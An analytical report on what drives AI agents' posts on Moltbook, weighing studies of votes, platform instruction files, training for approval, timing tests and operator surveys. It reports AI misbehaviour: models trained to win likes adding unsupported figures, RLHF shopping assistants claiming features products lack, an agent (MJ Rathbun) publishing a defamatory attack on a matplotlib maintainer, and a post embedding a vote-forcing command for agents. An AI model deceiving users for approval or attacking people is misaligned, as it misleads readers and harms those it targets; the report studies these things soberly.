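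Votes from people have some of the same faults. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment from 2013 in which adding a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely, although the content was the same. But downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of people's votes on Reddit, compared with well under 1% of votes on Moltbook, so a bad tip is more likely to lose visibility on Reddit.

An agent that imitated its own most upvoted posts on Moltbook would therefore mostly imitate the ones that other agents happened to see. Its score might rise, but that would be poor evidence that its advice had improved. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence that an agent is seeking attention.

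### Topics that the platform suggested

Instructions can lead an agent to popular topics even if it never looks at its votes. Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that one of Moltbook's early instruction files suggested things to post about: something the agent had "helped your human with today", a request for advice on a tricky problem, or a discussion about life as an agent. Li searched 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and found that only 5,585 (2.46%) matched a suggestion, more than half of them about agent life. The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes, 4.9 times the 7.74 average for other posts, and received 1.4 times as many comments.

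Part of this advantage may come from what the other posts contained. Li classed 52.5% of them as promotional, compared with 16.6% of the posts that fitted a suggestion, and voters may have ignored advertisements. This can't be the whole explanation. Even if promotional posts had received no upvotes, the remaining posts would have averaged about 46 upvotes in the suggested group and 16 in the other, a ratio of 2.8. But nobody assigned the topics at random, so the agents that took up the suggestions may have differed in other ways, such as when they posted. A few very popular posts can also distort the averages. A single post with 25,000 upvotes would add about 4.5 to the average of the suggested group.

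The expression "my human" shows how a suggestion can look like spontaneous behaviour. It attracted attention in the site's first days, when people were looking for signs that agents had developed their own culture. Li traces it to the instruction file, which contained the phrase. Its frequency fell from 17.2% to 4.4% after a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February, and Li attributes the drop to an interruption in the suggestions. The drop is weak evidence for this, because all five of the other themes Li tracked also became less common, by factors of between 1.5 and 7.2. The wording of the file is much better evidence.

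An agent with no problem to solve may ask for help with a tricky one because a file suggested it. The post would look like honest curiosity and would probably do well, and anyone who worked out an answer might be helping nobody. But a suggestion to share something useful can also prompt an agent to describe a real fix from that morning. A match with a suggested topic therefore shows only that the file might explain why the agent posted, and a reader has to judge the content separately.

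Feng and colleagues disagree with Zerhoudi and colleagues about which influence matters more. Feng and colleagues write that agents "respond strongly to social rewards", while Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the checklist. They found that agents largely ignored general encouragement to upvote, and that the share of comments with an upvote rose only after upvoting became an explicit step, and then only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. Their before-and-after comparisons have no control group either, but some of the changes that followed edits to the files were too large and sudden for gradual drift to be a good explanation.

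A controlled experiment also supports the idea that instructions influence how agents write. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in the spring, after Meta had bought the site. All thirteen followed the same checklist, but the researchers varied the personality file, the model or the operating rules. The table shows the average length of posts and comments by some of these agents.

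| What the researchers changed | Agent | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default files, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Control | 92 |
| Personality file | Oracle, meant to speak rarely | 9 |
| Personality file | Contrarian, meant to debate | 122 |
| Personality file | Explainer, meant to share information | 261 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 96 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 |

These agents could all have earned votes on the same site in the same week, yet the highest average length was 28 times the lowest. The personality file had the largest effect, and the choice of model also mattered. However, each condition had only one agent, and the prompt that started each session reminded the agents in the personality test to follow their file. Wilson and colleagues measured length and style but did not test the effect of votes. Instructions can greatly change an agent's writing, but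 rewards could still have a smaller effect.

Rewards can also change an agent's posts through its operator, even if the agent never reads its score. An operator who notices that warnings about lost memory draw votes can edit the agent's instructions to ask for more such warnings. If many operators had done this, posts should have moved toward whatever had been popular, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found no such movement on average, so the practice was probably uncommon on Moltbook in early 2026. Operators would have more reason to do it on a site that pays for views.

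### Training a model to win likes

Training, unlike votes and instructions, changes the model itself. The agent can then favour attention-getting text even when it cannot see its score and its instructions ask for accuracy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts that win the approval of a simulated audience.

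In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". Twenty simulated readers then each compared two candidate posts, commented on them and chose one to like. GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, using a different character description for each. El and Zou kept the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning that the model had written before it, and trained the model on both. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, minimises the average of

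−log P(winning post and its reasoning | article),

which makes text like the winner's more probable in future. A second method, text feedback, adds a similar term for each reader's comments, so that the model also learns to predict what readers will say about a pair of posts.

The choice of winner does not reward accuracy. The readers' prompt includes the two posts but not the article, so they cannot check a figure against its source. If an invented detail made a post more appealing, training would favour it.

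El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new articles. They used GPT-4o to find posts containing figures that were not in the article, and counted these as disinformation. They also repeated the whole experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of a short biography. The table gives the social media results for both audiences.

| Simulated readers | Model | Training method | Comparisons won against untrained model | Posts with figures not in the article, before and after |
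|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
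| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.1% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Training made the posts more popular in all eight cases. Unsupported figures became more common in three and less common in five. The paper's best-known result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement, comes from the second row. Posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

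Chance probably explains some of the differences in the table. Before training, Qwen had learned nothing from either audience, yet its rate was 1.66% in one half of the experiment and 2.70% in the other. With about a thousand posts per condition, gaps of one or two percentage points can easily arise by chance. Qwen's increase after text feedback is the most convincing because it appears in both halves and is more than two points in one of them. Its increase after rejection fine-tuning did not recur with the second audience.

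Training for likes can therefore make a model less accurate, but whether it does depends on the model, the method and the audience. The results for sales pitches, which are closer to what an agent writes when it promotes its operator's product, were more consistent. Misrepresentation increased in all eight cases, though it affected at most 3.58% of pitches. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the model trained with text feedback said it was silicone, a detail missing from the product description.

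The test for disinformation is also narrow. It misses false claims that contain no numbers, and it counts correct figures as disinformation if the model got them from elsewhere. Its labels matched human labels on 18 of the 20 social media examples that El and Zou checked, so it seems to detect unsupported figures fairly well. It provides little information about exaggeration, false urgency or invented experiences, which may be more common in posts that offer advice.

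### What a simulated audience leaves out

The simulated readers had to like one of two posts, whereas real readers can ignore both. Real readers can also check claims and unfollow accounts that mislead them, and El and Zou acknowledge that outside knowledge and penalties for fabrication might reduce the harm. Some of the simulated readers were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Because one model simulated every reader, its bias towards certain styles may have influenced all twenty choices.

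El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people, but only for sales pitches. Participants chose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models, and they favoured the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. Only 38 people made these choices, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 independent choices would be. The test doesn't show that people would like the trained models' social media posts, or that they would still prefer the descriptions after receiving the products.

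Using models as readers is less of a problem when studying a site like Moltbook, because the voters there are models too. El and Zou make a similar argument about future markets in which agents buy from other agents. But Moltbook's agents vote rarely, and they vote on whatever the feed shows them instead of choosing between two posts on the same subject. A model trained on their votes might therefore learn less about persuasion than one trained on feedback from the simulated readers.

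Many operators could afford such training. A single run took El and Zou one to two hours on one graphics processor. They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks. The social media gains were small, and text feedback with the biographical readers made the model slightly less popular. However, most operators probably use a general-purpose model without training it further, so the effects of ordinary training on approval are more relevant to their agents.

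### Training a model to satisfy users

Developers commonly train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this method affected shopping assistants built from two small Llama models trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction.

In each scenario, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices. The researchers varied the assistant's information, which showed that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or neither. The customer would be most pleased to hear that the cheapest product had the feature, whether or not it did. The table shows how often the Llama-3-8b assistant said it had the feature.

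| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Users were happier with the assistant after training, giving more than 80% of its answers the top rating, but its recommendations became much less informative. Before training, it was about 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it didn't (87.5 ÷ 11.8). After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. By Bayes's rule, a customer who started with even odds that the product had the feature should have moved to 7.4 to 1 on hearing the claim before training, but only to 1.4 to 1 on hearing it afterwards.

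Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether training had confused the assistant or made it indifferent to the truth, as in Frankfurt's account of bullshit. They estimated the model's belief from the probability it gave to an answer in a multiple-choice question, and defined a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. A truthful model has an *r* near 1 and a consistent liar has an *r* near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its estimates scores close to 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, while the estimates themselves seemed not to have deteriorated much. The assistant apparently still had the information but relied on it less when making claims. A model that says yes to nearly everything will tend to score high on this index, so the result partly restates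 the table. Treating answer probabilities as beliefs is also open to dispute.

Training also led the assistant to make more statements that were literally true but misleading, and the harm to customers' choices associated with them nearly doubled. A reader who checks each sentence of a post for errors would miss this kind of advice.

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues changed only the prompt. They told several larger models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own commercial interests. Unverified claims increased by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An operator's instruction to sell can therefore make a model's advice less reliable even without further training, and may add to any habits the model learned from ratings.

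The size of these effects in current agents is uncertain. The models in the RLHF test were small and are now old, and they were trained more narrowly for immediate satisfaction than a general assistant probably would be. The broader labels, such as empty rhetoric, are also subjective, and human raters agreed on them only slightly more often than chance. The claims about product features are easier to check because the researchers chose what information the assistant had.

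The result is relevant to online posts because they also tend to win approval before anyone has tried their advice. Liang and colleagues' assistants earned ratings for sounding helpful before the customer could discover that a feature was missing. On Moltbook, half of the posts that received any comments got the first one within 55 seconds, too soon for most readers to have restored a backup or tested a fix. Training a model on such early reactions, or editing an agent's instructions to win more of them, would select for advice that sounds useful on first reading.

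## Was the post the agent's own doing or its operator's?

Votes, checklists and training matter less if an operator tells the agent what to post. The purpose of an ordered post depends on what the operator wanted from it, while the purpose of a post the agent made at a scheduled check depends on its standing instructions and training. Readers can rarely tell which kind of post they are seeing, so researchers have tried to infer it from the timing of posts, leaked records and what operators say.

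### A test based on timing

The timing test in Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* relies on the heartbeat. An agent that a timer wakes should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents whenever it suits them. Li measures evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap.

Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4, 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours. Their mean is 4 hours and their standard deviation about 0.32, so the CoV is about 0.08. A second agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.1, 14 and 1 hours. Their mean is 4.86 hours and their standard deviation about 5.66, so the CoV is about 1.16. The two agents post about equally often, but Li would class the first as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

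| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous (very regular) | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous (regular) | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced (irregular) | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced (very irregular) | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Authors with fewer posts weren't classified, so these groups make up only 2.7% and 9.6% of all 55,932 authors in the data. The test classifies whole accounts, so it can't show which of an account's posts a person prompted.

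These figures come from the version of the paper dated 12 February 2026. Five days earlier, Li had classed 26.5% of authors as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li attributes the change to leaving comments out of the calculation and to observing accounts for fourteen days instead of ten. The first version also accepted accounts with only three posts, which may have mattered. Calculated as above, the CoV of *n* gaps can't exceed √(*n* − 1). An account with three posts has two gaps, so it could never score above 1, however erratic it was. (Another common formula for the standard deviation raises this limit to 1.41.)

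The evidence supporting the test also changed. In the first version, 28.5% of very irregular accounts had an owner with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of very regular ones, and irregular accounts scored higher on signs of promotion or contrived writing. In the second version, neither owners nor content was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that the three signals capture different aspects of human influence, but the same result would appear if timing didn't measure human influence at all.

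### Why an automatic agent can look irregular

The heartbeat makes an agent visit the site, but the agent doesn't have to post each time. Suppose it visits at exactly equal intervals and posts with probability *p* on each visit, regardless of what it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CoV = √(1 − *p*).

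To score below 0.5, the agent must post on more than 75% of its visits. If it posts on one visit in ten, its expected CoV is about 0.95, and with only a few posts it could easily score above 1 by chance, even though nobody has prompted it. Real agents don't decide at random, but one that posts only when it has something useful to report will usually have uneven gaps too. The test may therefore misclassify some of the agents whose advice is most likely to be sincere.

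The operator's computer can have a similar effect. An agent might post every hour from 8:00 to 17:00 on a laptop that its owner switches off overnight. Each day would then have nine gaps of one hour and one of 15 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.75. Li's test would classify this agent as human-influenced because the laptop is off overnight.

Scripts that post in bursts look even less regular. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data, and 99 had a CoV of 0.7 or more, their threshold for irregular timing. The busiest agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, much faster than anyone could prompt it. Irregular timing therefore need not mean that a person was intervening. The result doesn't show how often Li's test is wrong, because these were extreme accounts and the figures include comments, while Li leaves out comments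 and gaps shorter than one second.

A script probably produced the 118 identical "Karma for Karma" posts in Li's data, all of which came from very irregular accounts. 10a Labs found two accounts posting this slogan at a speed that would require a script. An operator presumably wrote or ran the script, but that is different from prompting an agent by hand.

The test can also make the opposite mistake. If an operator writes an advertisement and has the agent publish a version every four hours, the account will look autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat this way, and that the study had no accounts whose true history was known. The test's false-positive rate, the share of self-running accounts it wrongly calls human-influenced, is therefore unknown. Researchers could measure it by running their own agents, prompting only some by hand, and applying the test to all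 of them.

### The shutdown as a check on the test

Li's main validation uses a shutdown that followed a security breach. When Moltbook returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's access key, so operators had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated accounts returned first. The 36.9% matches the first version of the paper. The equivalent figure in the second version is 54.8%, which leaves a smaller but still large difference.

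Elsewhere in the same version, Li gives the opposite account. The share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, supposedly because timer-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged". Both observations could be true if irregular accounts dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days, but Li's explanations conflict because only one requires operators to reconnect timer-driven agents. If Moltbook cancelled every key, all agents needed a person's help to return, and the order in which they returned may mostly reflect how closely their operators were watching.

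The shutdown may also have made regular accounts look irregular. Li's stated rules remove gaps shorter than one second but not the gap caused by the shutdown. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.02, just above the threshold for human influence. Agents that had posted before the shutdown and came back quickly would therefore tend to count as irregular whoever was running them, which could account for much of the 87.7%.

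Even the dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours but places it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. Li's introduction gives the start as 1 February, which would make it 44. Either way, the site should have been offline throughout 2 February, yet Li counts comments from that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around then. Until someone explains this, the shutdown can't provide much support for the test. Very regular posting is still reasonable evidence that a timer was running, but irregular posting is weak evidence that a person was involved.

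### Where the viral themes began

Li used the timing test to investigate six themes that had attracted attention outside the site. For each, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, classified its author and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. Li counted a theme as probably human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1 or its share of content fell by more than half.

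| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a joke religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
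| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six first authors. If those four had been drawn at random from the classified accounts, the probability that none would be autonomous is (1 − 0.153)⁴, or about 51%, and the probability that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. These results would therefore be unsurprising even if an account's timing had nothing to do with whether it starts a theme.

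A theme's fall in popularity is also weak evidence that humans seeded it. "My human" fell by more than half, and Li would have counted it as human-seeded if Li had not known that the phrase was in Moltbook's instruction file. The other themes may have declined because the novelty wore off, or because many new agents arrived with different interests.

The keyword search may also have missed the real origins. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers that post's sophistication a sign of careful human writing, and draws a similar conclusion from the absurdity of the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 prophet seats were still available. But language models can easily write both sophisticated and absurd posts.

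Harlan Stewart found a link between two viral screenshots and people marketing apps. This is better evidence of human involvement than an irregular posting schedule, because it identifies someone with a reason to want each post seen.

### What the exposed database revealed

A security flaw in Moltbook's database provided more direct evidence that people could control what appeared under agents' names. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers found a key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. Because Moltbook had not restricted what the key could do, anyone could use it to read the whole database, including the credentials of every registered agent. The researchers also used it to edit an existing post. They reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours later.

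The repair didn't stop people from posting as their own agents. According to Wiz, the site had no way at the time to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. So a person could have written any given post from that period, but Wiz did not measure how many people did so.

GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* gives a rough estimate dating from after Meta bought the site. The company's AI detector classed 117 of the posts (87.3%) as AI-written, seven as mixed and eight (6%) as human-written. The eight human posts attracted about 42% of all the comments, but one or two busy threads could produce that figure, and a few detector errors would change it greatly. GPTZero also sells the detector. The 6% is compatible with Li's 54.8%, because an operator who tells an agent to write about a subject influences the post without typing any of it.

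The database also contained about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) thought could undermine the mythos around the site. By contrast, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* used later data and found that a different X account had claimed each of the 845 agents it listed for a survey of operators.

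The two findings describe different groups. Wiz counted every registration, and one bot was reported to have registered more than 500,000 accounts. Most registered agents may never have posted, since Li found only about 56,000 agents that had posted by 10 February, fewer than 4% of Wiz's count. The average of 88 is therefore a poor guide to how many agents the typical poster's operator had. The list of 845 included only agents that had posted regularly for some time, wrote unusually distinctive posts and had an owner whom the researchers could identify, so anonymous fleets would mostly be missing from it.

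Separate X accounts can also belong to one person. Li found that 30.9% of 18,651 owner accounts had no followers. Some may have been disposable, but others probably belonged to people who joined X only to claim an agent.

None of these counts shows who initiated a post, because a person with a hundred agents may let them all post without direction, while someone with a single agent may dictate everything it writes.

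### An attack on a software maintainer

A case outside Moltbook is documented in more detail. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

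In a post in The Shamblog's series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the timing of the agent's activity. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, and it published the attack eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

Unlike Li's test, this reasoning depends on the absence of a long break for sleep. That is a better sign of automation for an agent that responds to other people, since the gaps between its actions will be uneven even if nobody prompts it. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but thought the result mostly reflected when people in the United States were active. Even 59 hours without a break can't rule out an instruction from the operator because, as Shambaugh points out, someone could have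 begun the session by telling the agent to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that The Shamblog published, the operator said they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" appears to be missing. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

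The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. OpenClaw's default personality file invites the agent to revise it, so the agent may have written the line itself. If that line contributed to the attack, there may be no simple answer to whether the agent or the operator was responsible for the post. The operator had chosen a setup in which the agent could rewrite its own instructions and publish without approval.

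Shambaugh put the probability that the agent had written the attack without direction or approval at 75%, that the operator had directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person had written it or prompted it in an ordinary chat at 5%. The agent had researched and written long posts very quickly, in a style very different from the operator's own misspelled statement, which supports the first explanation. But the operator was anonymous, could have sent messages during the 59 hours and had a reason to play down their role, which supports the second. Someone created a RATHBUN token within two hours of the story becoming popular, but Shambaugh thought an opportunistic outsider was more likely to be responsible.

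To support the third explanation, Shambaugh cited Li's study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. But the study found irregular timing in 54% of the accounts that Li could classify. That is not a share of activity, and irregular timing is not evidence of impersonation. Without this figure, the third explanation, already unlikely, would be slightly weaker.

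Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the machines the agent ran on, so nobody can now settle the question from the agent's records. It is also unclear how common such cases are. In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples, and Matias (2026) expected both unintentional and directed harassment to become more common.

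### How much operators direct their agents

MJ Rathbun's operator described an arrangement between dictating posts and leaving the agent alone. Interviews with people who run agents on Moltbook suggest this is common. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* interviewed 11 operators in July and August 2026 and then surveyed 53.

User E, one of the study's interviewees, talked with his agent at length about books and personal experience but gave it no narrow task because he wanted to see what it would do "when I'm not involved". User A first had his agent write about the affordability of food, then added finance when its replies became repetitive. User K chose the source material and prohibitions for his agent, which worked within an investment-analysis system. Asked about this arrangement, the agent replied, "Inside those walls I decide quite a lot". Such a reply is weak evidence about how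 the model works, but it matches User K's description of the setup.

User J used his agent to promote his professional platform. He told the researchers that he cared little what its posts said, as long as they earned karma and the site didn't treat them as spam. His agent summarised the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." Even if the agent had chosen the subject, wording and timing of every post, it would still have been seeking attention for its operator.

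Operators often seem to keep steering their agents after setup. Of the survey's 53 respondents, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly. Just over half had given their agents their own material, and 45.3% had assigned them a persona. All of these agents had passed the study's check for regular activity, so an agent that posts fairly steadily may still be under frequent human direction.

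These operators were probably more involved than most. The survey went only to people whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts, and fewer than one in five of them gave a usable response. It also relied on operators' own accounts, since Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post. A log of which message or timer started each run would be better evidence of who initiated that run, but the operator would have to share the log and could alter it first.

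Even a complete log would not establish a post's purpose, because who initiated it and whether it was meant to help are separate questions. An operator may order a sincere warning about a dangerous flaw, and User J's agent might publish a similar warning unprompted to collect votes.

Knowing who initiated a post could still help if posts ordered by operators sought attention more often than others, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. In the first version of Li's study, threads started by regular accounts attracted more comments on average (24.8) than those started by irregular accounts (21.8). In the second version, irregular accounts' threads attracted more (24.3 compared with 14.7). Li suggests that operators were crafting posts to win replies, but the irregular accounts' posts were also longer, and longer posts on Moltbook generally attracted more engagement. Since irregular timing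 is weak evidence of a person's involvement, neither result establishes that operators' orders make posts less sincere.

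## What do the text and the account's record reveal?

Timing and leaked records mainly help show who controlled an account. Readers and moderators more often judge a post's purpose by its wording and the account's other posts. Both can mislead, because many habits that look suspicious in a person are normal for an agent.

### How to weigh a signal

The comparison used for the Larder post works for any feature of a post or account:

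strength of a signal = P(signal | engagement-seeking) ÷ P(signal | sincere).

As before, a reader multiplies the odds by this number, so a strength of 1 changes nothing, however odd the feature looks.

The absence of a signal also has a strength. Suppose 10% of engagement-seeking posts and 1% of sincere ones ask for votes. A request then has a strength of 10, but the lack of one has a strength of 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. Seeing no request therefore gives a reader hardly any more reason to trust the post.

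Studies of Moltbook rarely know what an agent was told to do, so they can't measure either probability. They can measure how common a signal is overall, and this sets a limit. If a share *s* of posts is engagement-seeking and a larger share *f* of all posts shows the signal, the signal is strongest when every engagement-seeking post shows it:

highest possible strength = (1 − *s*) ÷ (*f* − *s*).

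When nearly every post shows a signal, *f* is close to 1 and so is the limit.

### Why an author's silence says little

On Moltbook, an author's silence after giving advice is only weak evidence that the post was written to attract attention. Someone who ignores every follow-up question seems less interested in helping, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the author never commented in 91.4% of the 519,297 threads that had any comments. If half of those threads were engagement-seeking, silence could be at most 1.21 times as common in them as in the other threads. If a fifth were, the limit would be 1.12.

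Silence from a thread's author could be stronger evidence of engagement-seeking on Reddit, where authors take part in roughly 30 to 40% of their own threads, according to earlier research that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. If half of the threads were engagement-seeking, silence would be at most about 3.3 times as likely in those threads as in sincere ones, and the true ratio could be much lower.

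Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist for agents had no step for looking at replies to their own posts, so an agent could publish a careful fix and never learn that someone had asked about it. The new checklist made such replies the top priority, but the original poster took part in 12.7% of threads over the next four days, compared with 13.1% before. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the low participation to the missing step in one passage and to the underlying models in another, and neither explanation concerns why an agent posted.

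Returning to a thread is also ambiguous, because each reply adds to the comment count. *Agents in the Wild* treats commenting on one's own post as a possible sign of coordination, and found 1,183 agents that did it. That count would include an agent that came back to correct a faulty command. The content of the reply is more informative, because admitting a mistake helps readers and may lose the author some votes.

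### Wording that asks for attention

Direct appeals for votes are the clearest textual signal. *When Agents Talk* lists a post titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", which contained a command that would make an agent vote using its own access key. It is hard to think of a helpful reason to publish such a command, except to warn others about it, as a security researcher might.

Most appeals are milder. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, searched LinkedIn posts for phrases such as "comment below" and "follow for more". Of the 559,149 posts they used for comparisons within each author's work, 3.1% asked for comments. These received about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, with length and other features held constant. An operator who wants engagement therefore has a reason to ask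 for it, but a sincere adviser may also write "comment if this fails on your machine" and use the answers to improve the fix.

The features most closely tied to engagement are harder to recognise as bait than direct requests for engagement. Wu and colleagues analysed why posts with more AI writing got more engagement, and found that greater length accounted for 59.9% of the association, fewer links for 34.0%, and requests for engagement for only 4.8%. Posts with a link also got 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without one. These are correlations, but they suggest that an author seeking engagement on LinkedIn might leave out the link to the evidence, which would also make the post look less like an advertisement.

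What attracts attention also differs between sites. Posts that ended with a question got slightly fewer reactions on LinkedIn, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found that questions were associated with 1.8 times as much engagement on Moltbook.

### Confessions, drama and missing details

*Spam Patterns on Moltbook* describes a less direct kind of appeal. It contains notes by tom, an agent built on a Claude model, from a month of reading the site. For weeks, one account posted vague prompts such as "Who else is still running at 3am?" One of its posts also linked to a suspicious file presented as a skill, a set of instructions that gives an agent a new ability. Tom described the prompts as designed to generate engagement without saying anything, but had no access to the account's instructions.

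Reflective posts may well attract votes. Among the posts with more than 50 comments in *When Agents Talk*, 27 on consciousness and subjective experience averaged 100.9 upvotes, while 45 on debugging and automation tools averaged 5.6. But agents use reflective language whether or not they want votes, because persona files and Moltbook's suggested topics encourage it. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) found identity-related language in 68.1% of unique messages from the site's first days. If a fifth of those messages were engagement-seeking, identity-related language could be at most 1.7 times as common in them as in the rest.

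A dramatic story is also hard to interpret, because disks do fail and some security warnings really are urgent. It helps to look for details that a reader could check and find wrong, such as a version number, an error message or a command. A reader can't check an agent's statement that it felt dread. Details only count in a post's favour once someone has checked them, because the models trained to win likes in El and Zou's experiment also produced exact figures, some of which were not in the article.

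Missing specifics are too common on Moltbook to reveal much about intent. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) compared the words in about 50,000 comments with those in the posts they answered and in ten random posts. They report that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post. They then used a Claude model to classify 2,000 comments. It classified 42.6% of the comments that closely matched their posts as substantive, compared with 13.2% of the whole sample. The odds of being classified as substantive were therefore about 4.9 times as high for closely matching comments as for the whole sample.

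A close match between a comment and the post it answers is therefore a fairly good sign that the comment has some substance. It is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a seller can also read a post carefully and answer it in detail before naming a product.

Repeated mentions of one product are stronger evidence of promotion than a single mention. *Spam Patterns on Moltbook* describes an account called Undercurrent that posted seven times in two days, always leading back to the same offering. Another account, agentmoonpay, presented a payment product as a tool it had added to its own workflow, and ended with an installation command and a referral link. An agent that recommends whatever works should sometimes recommend something else, so naming the same product for many unrelated problems suggests a standing instruction to promote it. A referral link is even better evidence, because someone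 gets paid when readers use it. But readers can allow for that financial interest if the account discloses it and describes the product truthfully.

### What the classifiers measured

Several studies have labelled Moltbook's content automatically. Their labels overlap with engagement-seeking, but none matches it exactly.

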